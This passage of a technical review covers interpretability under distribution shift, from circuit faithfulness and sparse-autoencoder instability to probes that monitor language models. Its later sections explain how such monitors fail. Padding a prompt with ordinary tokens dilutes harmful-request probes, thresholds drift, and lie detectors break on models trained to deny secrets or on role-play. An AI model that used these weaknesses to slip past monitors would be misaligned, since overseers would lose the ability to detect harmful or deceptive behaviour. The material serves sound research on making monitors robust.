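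The simplest alternative, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism, is the model's *confidence score*, the average log-probability it assigns to the words of its answer. On the exam questions, the causal methods had no clear advantage over confidence scores. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the account of the mechanism is very incomplete. With longer Harry Potter passages, confidence in the key words of the answer scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation. The two methods scored similarly on the reworded Harry Potter prompt.

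Confidence is least reliable when the change in inputs affects the model most. In the city task, the researchers took the example cities from each of seven countries in turn. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, Llama's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

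A model's output probabilities can also contain more information than its answers do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every question in a test, so it was right only half the time. But it generally scored "yes" further above "no" when "yes" was correct. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81% without using internal activations. A fair test of an internal method therefore has to compare it with the full output probabilities after a similar adjustment.

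### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most robust predictors are activations that the model uses to produce its answer. They found that probes at many places in the network could predict whether the model would answer familiar prompts correctly. Only a few of these probes still worked on new prompts, and they were mostly at places where changing the activation changed the answer.

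The bracket models complicate this conclusion. Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its weight evenly over all earlier positions, removing any useful pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on new strings often changed considerably. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

On new strings, the effect of flattening attention also depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always favour brackets where the running total is below zero. Flattening attention made models with these heads follow the nesting rule less well, as one would expect. Sign-matching heads favour those brackets only if the total is still below zero at the end of the string. Flattening attention made models with these heads follow the rule better. The presence of sign-matching heads indicates that a model follows the nesting rule, even though the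 heads themselves make it follow the rule less well.

The researchers found this reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on new strings, but a forecaster has only familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

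A component that causes errors can still be a good predictor of a model's answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 models learn nesting and, as a side effect, develop a head that causes some errors. These models reject 90% of the new strings and would reject 95% without the head. The other 40 lack the head and reject none. The head's presence identifies the nesting models perfectly, even though removing it would make them follow the rule better.

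This works because Li and colleagues compare different models, whereas Huang and colleagues compare prompts given to a single model, which has the same heads every time. Only the activations differ between prompts, and an activation that doesn't affect the answer can look normal when the answer is wrong. Activations that do affect the answer are more promising, but Huang and colleagues found some in early layers that affect it strongly and still predict correctness poorly. This is probably because Llama computes them easily whether or not its answer turns out to be correct.

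The low correlation in the bracket experiment is a reason not to use ablation on familiar data to decide which components will matter on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablated components on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. Ablation also changed accuracy on familiar strings so little that a strong correlation may have been impossible. Counterfactual simulation is less prone to this problem because it repeats the intervention with the activation from each new prompt. If the mechanism stops working on those prompts, the score should fall.

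The two approaches also have different practical limits. Li and colleagues had to test many similar models on new strings to learn that a pattern predicts a rule, and the developer of a very large model usually has only a few. Counterfactual simulation needs just one model, but someone must already have a good account of how it does the task. It also needs the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but cannot forecast behaviour before such prompts arrive. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) notes that most existing probes have this limit because they predict properties of the current run. The paper describes a forecaster trained to predict, from one run of a reasoning model, how consistent the model's answers would be in further runs and how they would change with the input.

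Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that attention analysis meets none. The bracket experiment did meet the standard for prediction, but only for models with at most 153,000 parameters.

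### A missed line break in Claude

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) predicted a specific failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examines how the model continues text with a fixed line width. To break lines in the right places, the model has to track how many characters each line contains, although it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

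The researchers found activations that represent the number of characters since the last line break, and others that represent the width of the line. Certain attention heads compare the two to detect that the end of the line is near. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. To test this account, the researchers replaced the activations for one character count with those for another, which changed whether the model started a new line.

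They then looked at what the heads involved in counting do in other kinds of text. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended instead to "@@", a symbol used in listings of changes to computer code, where it can be a sensible place to start counting. It has no such role in ordinary prose, so the researchers expected it to disrupt the count there. They tested this on a sentence about aluminium, where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. When they inserted "@@" without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly.

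Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 other two-character sequences. With most of them, a line break remained the most likely next token. A few, mainly symbols used in code such as ">>" and "}}", seriously disrupted the line-break prediction. Many of these also drew attention away from the previous line break, which supports the explanation. However, this simple search required no knowledge of the mechanism to find similar failures. A prediction from internals would be more valuable for a failure too rare to turn up in a few hundred attempts.

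*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer that develops a representation of character counts similar to Claude's as it learns to predict line breaks. Ablating the representation has no effect early in training but does increasing damage as the representation develops.

### Harder problems and unplanned changes

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a harder test. Entrants must predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. For example, if a problem asks for a length in a triangle, the organisers can change the lengths of the sides. Entrants may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities. The organisers plan to use 180 problems, at least half of them never published online, and eight or more strong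 models.

The organisers' first baselines leave plenty of room for improvement. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last word of the problem was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69%. The results varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between parts of the data. The final leaderboard was due on 1 December 2026.

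More capable models may be easier to predict in some respects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a hidden belief variable and uses it to predict a model's decisions, for example when the prompt states betting odds. Its predictions for new wordings and subject areas were more accurate for more capable models, which behaved more consistently across settings.

In all the tests of internal mechanisms, the researchers chose the change in conditions. Li and colleagues designed strings on which two known rules give different answers. Huang and colleagues looked for changes that noticeably lowered Llama's accuracy but did not change the correct method. The competition organisers tell entrants which type of change to consider and leave out problems where its effect is unclear. In ordinary use, a developer may not know what has changed or which internal variable to check.

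None of these experiments involved an agent that takes many actions in an environment, and none tested dangerous conduct. The closest to the latter was the one in which Llama was told to hide what it knew about Harry Potter, where the worst failure was naming the book. To test predictions of dangerous conduct in the same way, researchers would need a model that behaves well on familiar inputs but dangerously on some new ones, and they would need to know which new inputs cause the dangerous behavior.

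## Does an explanation hold beyond the data it was found on?

Researchers usually test an explanation on the kind of input they found it on, so it can fit that data perfectly and still fail under distribution shift.

A common way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network and eliminate components one at a time. To remove a component, a program patches it, for example with zero or with its average activation over a dataset, and then runs the network on that dataset. If the outputs stay close to the original network's, the component stays out. Otherwise, the program restores it before testing the next one.

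*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the network really performs. Researchers often score a circuit's faithfulness by comparing its answers with the network's:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs in the dataset on which the two answers agree).

A perfect score is compatible with failure elsewhere. Take a network that computes

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1),

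and suppose that x₂ never exceeds 1 in the dataset. The second ReLU then always outputs 0, so the program removes it, and the remaining circuit has an error of zero. If x₂ is 4 in use, the network's output is 3 higher than the circuit's. More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the removed component does nothing on that data.

Researchers can also misread the components they keep. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, with training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest a bias about professions. Researchers cannot tell which it is from the training data, but they could find out by testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse.

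### Simplified models on new inputs

Many interpretability methods simplify a model by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most, because a person can plot and study those. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues built such simplified models and ran them alongside the originals to measure how far the explanations can go wrong.

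Their first models were two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers simplified the vectors that this head compares, in one case to just four directions. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have expected the original to fail.

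Another simplification made the opposite mistake. The researchers forced the head to put all its weight on the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

One likely reason for these gaps is that a network can represent an important feature weakly. The directions with the most variation seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only two directions, but it did no better than chance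 on the hard one until they kept at least four.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest where the model had to copy something exactly. Simplifying one attention head that helps repeat earlier names reduced agreement with the original model on those names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so an explanation may hold under some shifts but not others. The researchers think that fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gaps.

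### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even on familiar data, the explanation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations.

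The researchers then worked in the other direction. They wrote down two accounts of how XOR could be built from simpler gates and searched the network for activations that behaved like the intermediate results. To pass, changing an activation had to change the answer in the way the account predicted, which is the same test Huang and colleagues used to locate a variable in Llama. Both accounts passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

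Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings. The researchers could not count every circuit in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

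One could accept several explanations of a network as long as each predicts its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Those formulations agree everywhere, whereas the 85 circuits only have to agree on the inputs the researchers tested, which were the four XOR inputs with a little noise added. The circuits could give different outputs on an input such as (0.5, 3).

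Having several explanations can also help. An input for which two of them predict different outputs is a good test, as strings like "))((" were for the two bracket rules.

### Features that change with the seed

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, even when they see the same data in the same order and differ only in their random seeds (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Sparse autoencoders were supposed to make explanations less arbitrary by listing the features a model really uses. If such a list exists, both autoencoders should find the same features.

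Each feature has one direction that detects it in the model's activations and another that writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both of its directions were paired with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

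In a comparison of nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Failing to find a feature such as "intends to deceive" in a single autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another seed might have produced the feature.

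The instability depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type gives more stable features, and earlier studies of small autoencoders had reported more than 90% overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that more training data also helps. It compared autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. The autoencoders learned to reconstruct the model's activations well much sooner, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features are stable.

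Ghosh and colleagues also describe a less worrying interpretation, from work by Gerasimov and colleagues. The unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, and together they occupy similar regions of activation space whatever the seed, so different autoencoders may be dividing up the same information in different ways. If so, the information is not lost, but a researcher who monitors one named feature may be tracking an arbitrary part of that information.

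### Features that change with the data

The choice of training text also matters. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using 400 million tokens of general text, mostly from the web, and the other using the same amount of chatbot conversation. They then tested how well each could represent the model's refusal direction, which they defined as its average activation at the end of harmful requests minus its average at the end of harmless ones.

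A single feature from the chat autoencoder reconstructed this direction better than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder. The three features that contributed most in the chat autoencoder were easy to connect with harmful or harmless requests. One of the top three in the web-text autoencoder responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

An ordinary quality check would have given little warning, because the web-text autoencoder still explained 75% of the variation in activations on chat data, compared with 81% for the one trained on chat data. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that learning a feature for them would do little to improve the autoencoder's reconstructions. The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that is rare in the training text, and catastrophic behaviour is likely to be very rare. Kissane and colleagues used only one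 small model and one autoencoder per dataset, so random seeds may explain part of the difference.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

All these problems come from judging an explanation on a limited number of inputs. A verifier can instead check a circuit against its network on every input in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines two properties to prove.

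Let N(x) be the network's output and C(x; a) the circuit's output when the removed components have activations a. Let R be the region, usually a small box around each of several example inputs. The circuit is *input-robust* if, with the removed components fixed at chosen values a₀, such as zero,

|C(z; a₀) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in R.

This property depends on the choice of a₀, and zero may be a value that a component never takes in practice. Let a(z) be the activations that the removed components really have when the network processes z. The circuit is *patching-robust* if

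|C(x; a(z)) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every example x and every z in R.

So the output on each example has to stay nearly the same whichever input in the region supplies the removed activations.

In the small network above, suppose the example is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.95, and each input may change by 0.1. The circuit without the second ReLU matches the network exactly on the example. But x₂ can reach 1.05, where the outputs differ by 0.05, so the circuit is not input-robust for δ = 0.02.

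To check a real circuit, the researchers place a copy of it beside the full network and give both the same input. The verifier treats the pair as one larger network and looks for an input in R on which their outputs differ by more than δ. To check patching-robustness, the researchers give the circuit and the full network different inputs, and the full network's activations replace those of the components removed from the circuit. They then eliminate components as before, but a component stays out only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the full network to within δ.

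Hadad and colleagues tried this with α,β-CROWN on four small image networks. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images and in a small box around each one. The table compares circuits tested only on the three images with circuits certified as input-robust. Sizes are averages.

| Network | Components | Largest change per pixel | Size when tested on images only | Share of these that match throughout the boxes | Size when certified | Time to certify |
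|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than half a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it found did not match the network everywhere in the boxes. Adding a few components fixed this. The ordinary search was at a disadvantage, however, because it used no altered images. Testing on many slightly altered copies would probably have caught some of the failures with much less computation than a proof.

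The result also depends on what counts as a match. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct label had to stay within 2 of the network's. When the researchers instead required the correct label to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

Between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits were robust to patching, depending on the network and on whether the researchers had patched with zeros or averages. The certified circuits were about the same size as the ordinary ones. But the CIFAR-10 circuits explain very little, because every method kept about 65 of the network's 72 filters.

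Larger regions cause the same problem. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A wider region includes more inputs on which some extra component matters, so proving that a circuit matches under a large shift may require keeping almost the whole network.

### What counts as the smallest circuit

People find small circuits easier to understand, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components that receive two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six. Because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂. In the table, a circuit matches the network if it outputs x₂ for every input.

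| Notion | Requirement for a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the match | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit of all six components is not locally minimal, because v₆ can be removed. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five components, but that circuit is also locally minimal.) The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal, because v₂ and v₃ can be removed together.

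Repeating the elimination until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. One pass is enough to give a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a match. This property fails in the XOR example, where v₁ alone matches but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when a circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided the patching region includes the input region. They also make the strong assumption that any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region is a pattern that some single input there produces.

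The researchers also calculate a lower limit on the size of any matching circuit. They look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network, because every matching circuit must contain at least one component from each group. In some runs, the circuit found by elimination was exactly this size, so no matching circuit could be smaller.

An explanation that is guaranteed to be minimal is not necessarily unique. For example, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal but share no components.

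### Turning an explanation into a bound on accuracy

A proof can also cover every possible input when the task is small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers worked out how the models do this. The head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets just over half the weight.

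They used this explanation to shorten proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a general argument that a calculation never overestimates the accuracy of such a model, plus the result of running that calculation on one model's weights. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Method | Operations | Proven accuracy, on average |
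|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head sets its weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method relies on a proof that this type of transformer is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from that sequence's numbers. This makes the calculation about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The third method's calculation is another 16 times shorter, but its bound is another 25 points lower.

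The bound falls because the explanation is only approximately true. For instance, a number's position in the sequence has a tiny but nonzero effect on the head's weights. An ordinary ablation test would replace an effect like this with its average and check whether accuracy drops, but a proof has to assume the worst value it could have.

A more faithful explanation therefore gives a better bound. Gross and colleagues found that models whose weights fit the explanation more closely tended to get higher bounds from proofs of about the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes grading any explanation of a network's mechanism this way, since a tight bound shows that the explanation is accurate and a short proof that it is simple. Such a bound cannot come from a lucky choice of test inputs, as a low circuit error can.

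The bound depends on how often each sequence occurs. The proofs assume that all sequences are equally likely, so a bound of 95.3% means the model may be wrong on up to 4.7% of them. If some sequences become ten times as common in use, the failure rate could reach 47%. Anyone who can describe the new mix of sequences can repeat the calculation for it. No version of the proof covers sequences of five numbers, which would need their own model and proof.

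### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless there is an explanation of why the terms do not all have the same sign.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer models. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying four matrices. Each of the four is close to a very simple matrix, as is their product. But when the researchers simplified the four separately and allowed for the worst combination of the leftover errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors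 cancel. As one option, they suggest assuming that errors behave typically, which would give an estimate instead of a proof. Zhang and colleagues made a similar compromise for the deeper layers of GPT-2.

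## Do detectors that read activations survive a change of conditions?

A probe reads a network's activations and can give a high score when something is wrong, even if nobody knows what most of the network's components do. Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, drawing on work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). But a probe is trained on examples, so distribution shift can cause both the probe and the model it monitors to fail.

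### From activations to an alarm

A linear probe reads the activation vector h at a chosen layer and gives it the score

s = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The usual training method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a probe that detects harmful requests, it adjusts w and b until harmful examples get probabilities near 1 and harmless ones get probabilities near 0. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

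Developers need a threshold to turn scores into alarms. They can score a set of harmless requests and choose the value that only 1% of the scores exceed, which should give a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A shift can break an activation-based detector in two ways. The model may encode harmfulness along a different direction, so that harmful inputs no longer score higher than harmless ones. Or harmful inputs may still score higher, but all the scores drift up or down, so that the old threshold no longer gives the intended error rates. AUC-ROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it can reveal a change of direction but not this drift.

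Suppose a detector's scores for harmless examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful examples follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The AUC-ROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, and the threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.33. The table shows what happens if new conditions move every score by 1.

| Conditions | AUC-ROC | False alarms | Harmful inputs missed |
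|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 1% | 25% |
| Every score 1 higher | 0.98 | 9% | 5% |
| Every score 1 lower | 0.98 | 0.04% | 63% |

Downward drift is more dangerous than upward drift because it can look like an improvement. The operator sees far fewer alarms but does not see the harmful inputs the detector missed.

### When the direction changes

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a language model's answers are. They kept the test questions fixed and made the training data less and less like them. Their measure is 1 if a probe ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table compares a probe on a middle layer with the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which needs no training data. The results are averages for Llama-3.1-8B on three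 datasets with short answers.

| Probe's training data | Probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

On datasets with long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, and the model's own probability was no better than chance. The size of the drop depends partly on the grading method and was often smaller when a language model graded the answers.

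When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested a new linear probe within each dataset, it could separate good answers from bad ones, so the activations still contained the information. They conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. A developer with labelled examples from the new conditions could therefore train a new probe, but nobody has such examples after an unforeseen shift.

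Some design choices affect a probe's score far more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Averaged over the two models in the study, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and probes on the last layer scored 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging activations over the whole answer, instead of using only its last token, made almost no difference on familiar data but raised the score from 0.09 to 0.25 after the change of task. More elaborate probes were not much more robust.

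Broader training data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for different kinds of true and false statements. Probes with more similar directions worked better on each other's data. A single probe trained on every kind of statement did about as well on each kind as the best individual probe, but training it requires examples of every kind.

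A probe can also keep working under a milder shift without retraining. In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari gave language models prompts that assigned eight duties to eight names and asked for the duty of one name. A probe could sometimes read the right duty from the activations even when the model answered wrongly, so the researchers treated disagreement between probe and answer as a sign of error. They then froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the kind of distracting text or its amount. Under each change, their detector identified errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models, by 0.10 in AUC-ROC on average. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six.

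The probes may have kept working because the structure of the task stayed the same throughout. The comparison with confidence may also overstate how strong the detector is. On familiar data, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible answers did almost as well as the detector, without using activations.

### When the threshold stops working

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how far thresholds drift in detectors for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They tested four detectors that use model internals on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks. A linear probe with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions raised false alarms on 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

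Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to around 5%, but the share of attacks the probe caught, averaged over the families, fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for real use.

This was hard to see from AUC-ROC. On Llama-2, the linear probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.88 for one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. This can happen if, for example, every attack scores higher than 88% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 12%. The AUC-ROC is then 0.88, but a threshold that 5% of harmless prompts exceed misses every attack. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. All these attacks were published ones, and nobody had adapted them to evade the detectors.

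Tehabsim and colleagues also showed that improving detection of one family of prompts can worsen detection of others. One of their detectors compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. On Llama-3, replacing some of the stored examples with ones resembling a family the detector had missed raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%.

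Early warnings of robot failure have a similar problem with thresholds. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 simulated episodes. A linear probe distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps with an AUC-ROC of 0.972. Checking whether the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly did no better than guessing.

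The same probe scored 0.689 when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it. This is better than chance, so the probe had learned to detect more than the rectangle. On unaltered images it averaged 3.3 warnings per episode, even though the researchers had set the threshold on those same episodes. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails on unaltered images too. The figure of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do in new situations, since the training and test episodes used the same starting positions.

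### Long prompts and Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly on short prompts. The training data also included some conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, but no long prompts. The researchers tested the probes on conversations of this kind and on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and its false alarms on long harmless prompts.

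| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

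The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 30 tokens of each kind then averages 2. If the attacker adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to almost −1, although the harmful passage is still there.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight most. This helps only a little, because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens still add up. The version with rolling windows takes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute a short harmful passage.

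Using the highest score gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant that relied on single high-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Another way to avoid the problem is to train on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. No design handled multi-turn attacks without greatly increasing false alarms elsewhere.

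### Detecting lies

Researchers usually train deception probes on lies they told a model to produce, but the lies that matter most may arise in other ways. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether probes trained on the first kind of lie also detect the second. They trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it when asked. One model believed that the user was female and adjusted its French grammar accordingly, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers used the models' written reasoning to check that the models held these beliefs.

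Cooney and colleagues tested a probe design that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had published in 2025. The probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.91 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.75 on lies the model had been trained to tell. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold had become almost useless. They also found an error in the code that set the threshold in the original study. Correcting it lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73%.

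A language model that read the models' reasoning was best at detecting the trained-in lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favours it, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the secret belief.

Role-play can reverse how a probe ranks true and false answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to act as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then scored true and false answers under the same instructions. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model gave the correct answer in its usual role. One probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", had an AUC-ROC of 0.90 when the true answers came from the model's usual role. When both kinds of answer appeared under the character's instructions, its AUC-ROC was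 0.33, so it tended to rate true answers as more dishonest than false ones.

Von Klinski and colleagues traced many such failures to other properties that accompany truth in the training data. A true answer is often also the answer that follows the instructions or that the model is most likely to give. When the model plays a flat-earther, false answers have both properties. Relying on these properties is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the surgical ink in the skin-lesion pictures. The researchers therefore trained a new probe that included examples where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 under the character's instructions and stayed above 0.90 on all three models tested. They expect that other misleading properties remain, because on one model an earlier probe passed their tests for three such properties but still scored 0.17 in role-play.

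*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail to carry over from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours separate probes for particular kinds of deception. The opposite approach is to train one probe on as many kinds as possible.

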